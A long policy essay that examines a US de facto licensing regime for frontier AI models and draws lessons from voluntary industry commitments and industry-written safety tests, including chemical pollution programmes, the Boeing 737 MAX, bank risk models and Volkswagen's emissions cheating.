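In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. The administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner says no single step creates a licensing system, but together they do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner also points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to read it.

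The government's position is that developers need no licence to release a model, and the June order disclaims any such requirement. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because that would chill "free speech and innovation". The disclaimer only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into one section of the order. Commerce could still use powers it claims under a different law, and it did so when it imposed export controls. Conner therefore goes a little too far in calling the controls a stark contradiction of the order.

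Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $130 million, and a sudden 18-day shutdown after launch would cost it $540 million. A developer that cares only about money should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 24% chance of a shutdown (130 ÷ 540). The government can raise that estimate without an explicit threat, but Kessler came close to making one. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

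Anthropic needed a licence in June, and OpenAI had strong reasons to treat a request as an instruction. Still, the experience of two companies in one month is limited evidence that every frontier release now needs approval. If participation is optional, publishing the seven pages would be an easy way to support that claim.

### Ad hoc power and rules as such

Commerce took two models off the market in an evening, while officials in California and New York cannot stop a release. Governments can evidently act fast enough to keep up with AI companies. But Commerce acted without an interagency review, a published threshold or a disclosed test, and the public cannot tell whether the shutdown made anyone safer.

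Much of the criticism was about this lack of process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic, which made a similar complaint, supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants that power to rest on a statute and on a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such critics might well accept a formal approval process like the one in Senator Schiff's bill.

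Other critics would oppose any such power, even if Congress wrote the law carefully. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the June order that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It preferred to have developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The order set up a similar system, but within a month the government was approving OpenAI's customers, so voluntary review did not prevent the choke point the institute feared.

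The fear of political abuse is reasonable. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so it is hard to rule out that the June letter was partly a punishment. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. A published threshold would make such favouritism easier to detect, though it would not prevent it. If two models had the same score and officials blocked only one, the blocked model's developer could point to the other in court.

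Published criteria can miss a danger nobody foresaw. Conner accepts that a president may need clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under those conditions, officials could still act within hours, as Lutnick did, but they would then have to show what they had found.

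## What did voluntary commitments achieve in other industries?

Most of the voluntary commitments that researchers have measured in other industries improved on what companies would have done anyway by a few per cent or not at all. Environmental programmes offer the best evidence, because large American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, whether or not they joined a programme. The information technology cases have less data behind them but resemble AI more closely.

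### Who deserves the credit for a 64% cut?

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies faced no penalty for declining to join or for joining and then missing the targets. In its final record, the EPA (1999) counted 1,294 members, 13% of the eligible companies, and reported that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early. By 1995 members had cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%.

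Some of the 24-point difference may predate the programme, because the baseline year was three years before it began. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditing arm, found that 40% of the reductions made by then had come before the programme existed, and that non-members had made 26% of them. If the count starts in 1990 instead, the EPA's figures show a cut of 55% for members and 36% for non-members, a difference of 19 points.

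Even that comparison can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. The EPA would have seen the same figures from a programme with no effect if companies that already planned to cut their releases by 55% joined for publicity that required no further cuts, and companies that planned to cut 36% stayed out. This is called a selection effect, and it can also work in the other direction. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, the comparison can miss the benefit of a programme that works.

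Researchers have disagreed about 33/50 largely because they handled this problem differently. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a 1999 study that linked the programme to significant reductions, and a 2007 study's argument that the effect vanished after accounting for changes over time.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, looked only at companies that had joined. They compared factories that had made their own commitments to the EPA with factories that had not, which avoided comparing joiners with non-joiners. Across 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies, they found no link between a factory's commitment and the fall in its releases. This design can miss a company-wide effect. If a company joined and then cut releases at all its factories, both groups would improve and the comparison would show no difference.

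Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on individual factories and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when they defined participation by company membership instead. So researchers still disagreed about one of the best-documented voluntary programmes 17 years after it ended.

Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure, 186 missed them. Those companies' combined releases rose by about 1% between 1990 and 1995, while they were members.

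### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. None of them set a limit on pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

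King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies with poor records were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

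To account for selection, King and Lenox also compared each company before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the same direction. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies, but it relies only on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 companies to 160. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this objection in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and add that the production data King and Lenox used were unreliable. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

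Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried another approach to the problem. They looked for an instrumental variable, which here means a factor that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the factory being studied. In their example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey. That pressure gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also bring in its Louisiana factory, but it does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana.

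In a sample of 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001, members did no better on average than comparable non-members, and in some calculations did worse. In the final 2013 analysis, which covered 3,278 factories, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. The method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one factory to another. If a company such as Dow did copy improvements from a New Jersey factory to one in Louisiana, membership would look more effective than it was, so a breach of this assumption probably can't explain the increase.

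The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. They studied 2,963 factories over the same period and estimated, using their main method, that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 factories, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100. Companies may have had a private reason to learn how to prevent accidents, because an explosion destroys their own plant and may kill their own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic releases.

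#### Did outside certification help?

The association began requiring independent certification in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared how members' and non-members' releases changed after that, using data on 821 factories from 1996 to 2010. They also used instrumental variables to allow for selection, and found that certification had no discernible effect on releases. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 factories and found no significant effect on accidents either.

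This may be because the auditors certified that a member had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the member could still choose the goals. An earlier draft of the study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), mentions better results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that uses similar audits. The two most systematic studies it reviews found that certified factories reduced their pollution more than others. Audits of management systems can therefore be useful, but they did not make Responsible Care effective.

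### About five per cent

The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited *Reality Check*, a book of case studies on seven voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their summary for Resources for the Future, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, reports estimated effects ranging from zero to 28%, with the 33/50 programme at the top. The effects of the energy and climate programmes were all below 10%, and typically near 5%.

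The case studies accounted for selection as far as their data allowed. The study of Climate Wise, an American greenhouse gas programme, compared members with similar non-members. It found little or no effect on fuel use and a slight rise in electricity use, and even these differences disappeared after two years. In the German cement industry, fuel efficiency improved under a voluntary pledge at about the same rate as in the previous two decades.

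The German result is less surprising given how easy the target was. In 1995, German industry promised to cut its energy use by up to 20% by 2005. According to Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, this required a cut of 1.3% a year, but industry had reduced its emissions by 2.3% a year from 1970 to 1993. The target therefore required less than business as usual, even though it specified an amount and a deadline.

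Denmark gave companies a stronger reason to keep their commitments. Energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement got back nearly all of a new tax, and had to repay the rebate if they did not follow through. The estimated savings were still only 2% to 8%. Across the seven programmes, incentives mostly affected how many companies joined. Participation matters because the total effect depends on members' share of emissions as well as how much they cut. If members cut their emissions by 5%, the total falls by 1% if they produce a fifth of it and by 4.5% if they produce 90%.

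The economists Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes are useful when a law lacks support or would take a long time to implement. But in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, they write that they have seen "no solid evidence" that voluntary action can produce fundamental improvements.

### European carmakers miss a target

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The European Commission said it would consider a law if the industry failed. The target applied to the association as a whole, so no individual carmaker had its own target.

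New cars sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average. The European Commission had announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and a 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in by 2015. Each manufacturer now had its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and faced a penalty for every car sold if it missed that target. By 2015 the average was just under 120 grams.

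Official emissions fell by about 1.5% a year between 1995 and 2008, and by about 3.5% a year over the next seven years. This comparison favours the law, but it is weaker evidence than the chemical studies. Promises covered all the large carmakers, so there is no similar group without one to compare them with, and fuel prices and car taxes also changed. Part of the later improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The gap between official figures and emissions on the road grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015, so the choice of test method hid some of the failure to reduce real emissions as much as the threshold intended.

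### Privacy promises and a signal nobody had to obey

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that only 14% of American commercial websites told visitors anything about how they used personal information. The online industry asked for time to regulate itself, and companies began posting privacy policies and displaying seals from private certification schemes.

The FTC surveyed websites again in 2000, using a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. In the random sample, 88% of sites posted some information about privacy. But among sites that collected personal information, only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the busiest group followed all four of the FTC's principles even in part. The principles were to tell users about data collection, give them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure. The survey could not show what websites would have done without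 self-regulation.

The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress passed no such law in the following two decades.

Do Not Track, a later attempt to give users more control, was a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user. Browser makers began adding it in 2011, and in February 2012 an alliance of advertising groups promised at the White House to honour it. Sending the signal was easy, since the browser only had to add one line to its requests. But a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, spent years arguing about which data a company could still collect after receiving it. When Microsoft switched the setting on by default, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed a user's choice. The advertising alliance left the group in 2013, and the group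 closed in 2019 without an agreement that companies would follow.

California later gave legal force to a similar browser signal, the Global Privacy Control. Its privacy law requires companies to treat the signal as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to do so. Engineers had designed a workable signal years earlier, but it took a law to settle how websites had to respond.

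#### From a promise to a code under the Digital Services Act

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign the EU's code on disinformation in October 2018. Each platform reported on its own work. In 2020 the European Commission complained that the code lacked common definitions and indicators, which made it hard to compare platforms or tell whether they were making progress.

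A new version of the code in 2022 had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Twitter withdrew the following year, as the voluntary code allowed. Since July 2025 the code has formed part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, a law that requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create. Joining remains voluntary, but independent auditors must check each year whether a very large platform has kept its commitments. Regulators can consider those commitments when deciding whether the platform has met its legal duties. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

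The platforms can still choose what to promise. Before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not take on the fact-checking commitments. Firmer enforcement can therefore lead companies to promise less, and researchers who looked only at the share of promises kept would record an improvement.

### What the better programmes had

Four features might explain why some commitments worked better than others: a measurable target, published data, a credible threat of legislation, and a penalty, such as expulsion, for members that don't comply.

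| Commitment | Measurable target | Data outsiders could use | Threat of law | Cost of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Yes, nationally; members chose their own | Yes, by law | In the background | None | Members cut more, cause disputed |
| Responsible Care | No | Yes, by law | In the background | Expulsion, unused | No gain on pollution, fewer accidents |
| Danish energy agreements | No overall figure | Verified energy audits | Tax already in force | Repay the rebate | Savings of 2–8% |
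| Carmakers | Yes, for the whole group | Yes | Explicit | None until 2009 | Missed the target |
| US website privacy | Only general principles | FTC surveys | Explicit, then dropped | Little | Policies common, full practice rare |
| Do Not Track | No agreed meaning | Little | Weak | None | Abandoned |
| Disinformation code, 2018 | No | Platforms' own reports | Growing | None | Rewritten, then tied to a law |

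Published data seems to have mattered a good deal. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* recounts that companies featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately went to the EPA and pledged to improve. In such cases, Congress had required factories to report their releases in the same units, and anyone could look up the data.

How challenging a target is matters as much as how specific it is, and the German pledge was specific but hardly challenging. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides that pooled nine earlier studies. Darnall concluded that specific and challenging goals lead to better performance, and suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves stronger goals than those inside it.

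The threat of law has the best evidence behind it. In 1998 the EPA set up a programme for metal finishers, who coat and plate metal parts, while drafting strict limits on their wastewater. More than 500 factories had joined by 2002. After testing whether the decision to join was distorting their results, Brouhle and colleagues found no robust effect of membership on air emissions. But their measure of the regulatory threat was associated with larger cuts among members and non-members alike. Comparing the two groups can therefore also mislead, because if everybody cleans up when a law may be coming, the groups look the same even though the pressure has worked.

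A threat of regulation is more credible when it has a deadline. In October 1998 the EPA, the chemical industry's association and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, asked companies to volunteer to screen widely used chemicals for hazards. Companies had until December 1999 to sign up, after which the EPA would turn to mandatory testing for the remaining chemicals, according to EDF's *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*. EDF's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reported that more than 190 companies signed up in the first round. The group's lawyer called this nearly 20 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. However, EDF had helped announce the programme, and it was counting promises to provide data rather than finished work.

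Expulsion is harder to assess because associations seldom use it. Competition law often limits how far they can punish members, and a company that leaves may lose little. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. Evidence from Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that impartial checks need specific requirements to check against.

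### Do promises prepare the ground for law or delay it?

According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft, American laws covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. This large increase is consistent with the view that voluntary commitments lead to legislation, but it doesn't show that legislators copied the programme. The Bhopal disaster had given both the industry and the government reasons to act, and they may have reached many of the same conclusions separately.

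The link is clearer in Europe. While the carmakers' commitment was in effect, the EU set up a system to collect emissions data on new cars, so by 2009 regulators knew what each manufacturer was selling. The disinformation code went further, since a text that platforms had helped write became part of how a law is applied. In both cases, the voluntary period gave officials practical information they would otherwise have had to guess.

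But voluntary commitments can also make regulation seem less urgent. Eleven years passed between the carmakers' commitment and the regulation. When the EPA issued its final wastewater rule in 2003, it exempted the metal finishers, even though membership in their voluntary programme had made no robust difference to emissions. Their trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation". Brouhle and colleagues do not show that the programme caused the exemption, and the EPA may have had other reasons for it.

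A commitment can both supply the data for a law and postpone it, as the carmakers' promise did. European officials had a numerical target and a deadline, so they could say in 2007 that the industry was going to miss its target. The FTC had survey results that were almost as clear, but a change of leadership was enough to end its request for a law. A government that accepts a promise instead of legislation would do better to write down beforehand what result would lead it to legislate.

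### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI companies have several of the same incentives as chemical companies. The public tends to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, so careful companies have a reason to want standards, though careless ones also have a reason to use them to avoid scrutiny. Nash, writing about American trade associations, observes that codes have emerged in industries that the public and the government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The September 2026 accord also resembles Responsible Care in that it calls for controls and checks but sets no maximum level of danger.

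The two industries' promises may also have similar effects in court. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a common voluntary practice can become a standard that careless developers are liable for ignoring. King and Lenox describe how the same rule can instead protect a company, which can point to its membership after an accident to show that it followed accepted practice. The effect would depend on how demanding the practice was.

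AI law has followed voluntary commitments much faster than law did in other industries. California enacted its law on safety frameworks two years after the first company published one. This supports the idea that voluntary commitments make later legislation easier, but only for requiring companies to have a framework, not for setting common thresholds.

AI differs most from other industries in measurement. A kilogram of benzene is the same at every factory and in every year, so a company can report how much it releases without having to interpret the figure. AI developers test different abilities with different methods, and they can change both between models. Nearly all the leading American developers have also signed at least one joint commitment, so there is no large group of similar non-signatories to compare them with. A study like King and Lenox's, which covered thousands of factories,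 would be impossible with only a handful of developers.

Pollution also adds up across factories, unlike some AI risks. If ten factories pollute equally and nine of them halve their releases, the total falls by 45%. The risk of someone using AI to make a bioweapon doesn't fall in the same way, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

Other industries could also rely on learning from disasters. Wildeford cites the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Regulators had time to study what had gone wrong before other dams failed. An AI failure might be much larger or affect many places at once.

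A small reduction in risk may not count as success when the possible harm is a catastrophe. A voluntary programme that cuts pollution by 5% has done some good, and companies can try for another 5% later. But if a model has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and the public will accept only one in a million, a commitment that reduces the chance by 5% leaves it at 0.95%, which is 9,500 times the acceptable level.

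## How well has it worked to let industry write its own safety tests?

Letting industry write safety tests has worked well for boilers and nuclear plants, and badly for one aircraft and for large banks. In all four cases, companies or their engineers supplied much of the technical method and the law gave it force. Voluntary programmes such as Responsible Care, by contrast, set no technical limits. The outcomes seem to have depended mostly on who checked the work and who bore the losses when the work was bad. In a fifth case, Volkswagen cheated on a government-written test of its diesel cars.

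| Case | Who set the acceptable risk | Who wrote the method | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Engineers, through safety margins that states made law | Engineers' committee | Inspectors from insurers and states | Catastrophic failures became rare |
| Nuclear plants | Federal regulator | Regulator for licences, operators' institute for its own inspections | Staff from other plants, and the regulator | Plants ran far more reliably |
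| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal regulator | Regulator in outline, Boeing in detail | Mostly Boeing staff | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Bank loans | Regulators, through a formula | Each bank | Each bank, with supervisors approving its models | Banks understated their risks |
| Volkswagen diesels | Government | Government | Carmaker, with government spot checks | Cheating went undetected for years |

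### Engineers write a law for boilers

In 1880, 159 boilers exploded in the United States, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Inspections and operating rules barely existed. ASME began that year as a place for engineers to exchange technical information. A law came only after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killing 58 people and injuring 117. In response, the state appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

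Other states started writing different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code and published it in 1915. Volunteers wrote it, including boiler makers and users. The code had no legal force of its own, but according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of it by law.

A manufacturer cannot certify by itself that a boiler meets the code. It needs an authorised inspector, who normally works for an insurance company or a government. Insurers lose money when boilers explode, so they have a reason to employ strict inspectors.

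*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. That is plausible but hard to prove, because steel and welding improved over the same decades and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors.

The engineers also helped decide how much risk was acceptable, though this looked like part of the method. Under the original code, a boiler had to withstand about five times its working pressure. The main rules for pressure vessels now use a factor of 3.5. A vessel that would burst at 500 pounds per square inch could therefore run at 100 under the old margin and at about 143 under the new one. Better materials and calculations justified much of the change, but engineers can't use them to determine how many explosions would be acceptable in exchange for cheaper boilers.

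Control over the code also gave companies a way to hurt their rivals, because nearly every state had adopted it and an unfavorable interpretation could shut a competitor out of most of the country. In 1971 executives at McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low, arranged for a letter asking ASME to interpret the code. One of them was vice-chairman of the committee responsible and helped shape the reply. The company's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that a competitor's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law in 1982.

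### Reactor operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new safety body, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit every American nuclear plant and compare how it is run with standards that the operators helped write. INPO reports the results to the operating company's chief executive, and at an annual meeting it has shown chief executives how one another's plants scored.

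Companies don't usually volunteer to regulate themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the nuclear industry's commitment to its recognition that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". After Three Mile Island, a second serious accident at any plant might have led to closures across the industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of the industry, takes its title from the same idea and describes a surprising success for self-regulation.

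The operators also had money at stake in one another's plants, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to help pay for a large accident at any American reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Plants that run steadily tend to have fewer equipment failures, but output is only an indirect measure of accident risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body.

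INPO relied on the NRC's power in at least one important case. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the plant owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. The presidential commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered a similar body for drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

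The NRC also kept the power to decide how much risk was acceptable. In 1986 it adopted a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident. If that existing risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, a plant may add 5 in 10 million. The operators could write demanding standards for training and maintenance without having to decide what risk of death was acceptable for people living nearby.

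Two sets of inspectors can still miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor's lid that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but leaves the public unable to judge its work.

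### Boeing's staff act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits catastrophic failures in an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours. A less serious failure, classed as "major", may occur 10,000 times as often, or about once in 100,000 flight hours. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how engineers classify a failure, and Boeing did much of the classification for the 737 MAX.

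The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more attention from the FAA. The company expected pilots to deal with a malfunction, and federal guidelines are based on pilots reacting within four seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

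The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew about this test told the FAA. Authorised representatives are Boeing employees, paid and supervised by the company, who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees oversaw 1,500 representatives.

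In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of them raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The representative did not tell the FAA, and no rule clearly required it.

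The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that Boeing had not submitted documents on a strengthened version of the software, and that key FAA engineers did not know about the change. The inspector general also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so better compliance would not have been enough.

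Delegation can't be the whole explanation, though. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Yet U.S. airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

Two features of the MAX case seem more important. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar or low-risk designs and keep new ones, but it handed over safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept. It had also given up some control over who did the checking, because a programme created in 2005 gave it a much smaller role in approving the people who acted for it. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

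The FAA later checked Boeing's work more directly. It had taken over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and on each 787 in 2022, and from September 2025 it alternated weeks with Boeing in doing them. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could again do all the checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

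This is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the government's, at least while they knew the FAA would compare results. It does not rule out that both missed the same defects, which is a real possibility because the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had found the agency's processes ineffective. The final checks also cover only whether Boeing built an aircraft correctly, so they would not reveal a dangerous design like the original MCAS.

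### Banks estimate their own risks

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Older rules required the same amount for most business loans, however risky the borrower was. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II allowed banks to use their own models instead. A bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula from regulators turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Regulators thus decided how much risk was acceptable, but banks wrote the method for measuring it and saved money when their estimates were lower.

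Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this incentive affected the estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans across in stages, because supervisors had to approve each model first. So a company could have one loan from a bank that had already moved it and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of default in the next year, but only the first bank's capital depended on its estimate.

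For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates affected how much capital the bank had to hold. Suppose a bank whose capital requirement doesn't depend on its estimate puts a company's chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the study. A bank that could reduce its requirement would put it at roughly 0.27% to 0.30%, and would need 12.5% to 17.5% less capital for the loan.

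The overall shortfall was larger. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. That implies a total requirement of about €80 billion instead of €46 billion.

Honest mistakes do not easily explain the pattern. The gap was widest where underestimating risk saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company. They also charged at least as much interest on these loans as on comparable ones, so their loan officers apparently recognised risk that the official estimates did not reflect.

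Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Risk estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when a bank switched systems. The problem was worst for loans made after the reform, which suggests that the models became less accurate once bankers had a reason to lend to companies that the models rated as safe. The study covers business loans in one country up to 2012, but it cites three other papers that found similar results elsewhere.

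Supervisors approved a bank's risk model only after the bank had used it for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it annually. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and banks understated risk most under the version of the rules that gave them the most discretion. The later Basel III agreement still allows the models, but a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of what a simpler standard method would produce.

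### A public test that a car could recognise

American regulators, not Volkswagen, wrote the emissions test that the company cheated on. They set a limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The test measures these gases in a laboratory while the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Carmakers do most of this testing themselves, and the government repeats some of it.

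Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test from clues such as the speed pattern and a steering wheel that hardly moved. The cars turned their emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down in ordinary driving, when some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including roughly half a million in the United States.

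Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2013 and 2014 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the excess. Volkswagen offered misleading technical explanations for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

The limit on emissions was public, measurable and fairly strict, and the company that broke it had no say in the test. The weakness was that the test was so predictable. Regulators could respond to this without making the limit secret. American regulators announced that they would also test cars in ways they would not disclose beforehand, and the EU added road tests in 2017.

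### When is it safe to delegate a test?

Industry-written safety tests have generally worked better when one company's failure hurts the others, inspectors do not answer to the managers of the company they inspect, failures are visible, and a regulator can redo the test.

| | Shared consequences | Independent inspectors | Visible failures | Regulator can redo the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Partly, through insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
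| Nuclear plants | Strong | Mostly, though they come from the same industry | Mostly | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Weak | No | Only after a crash | In law, but it lacked staff and information |
| Bank loans | Real, but governments often rescue banks | Partly, since supervisors relied on the banks' models | Slow to appear | With difficulty |
| Volkswagen diesels | Weak | Rarely | No | Yes, but the same test gave the same wrong answer |
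| Frontier AI | Weak | Some, but developers often choose and pay them | Some | Partly, and often only with the developer's cooperation |

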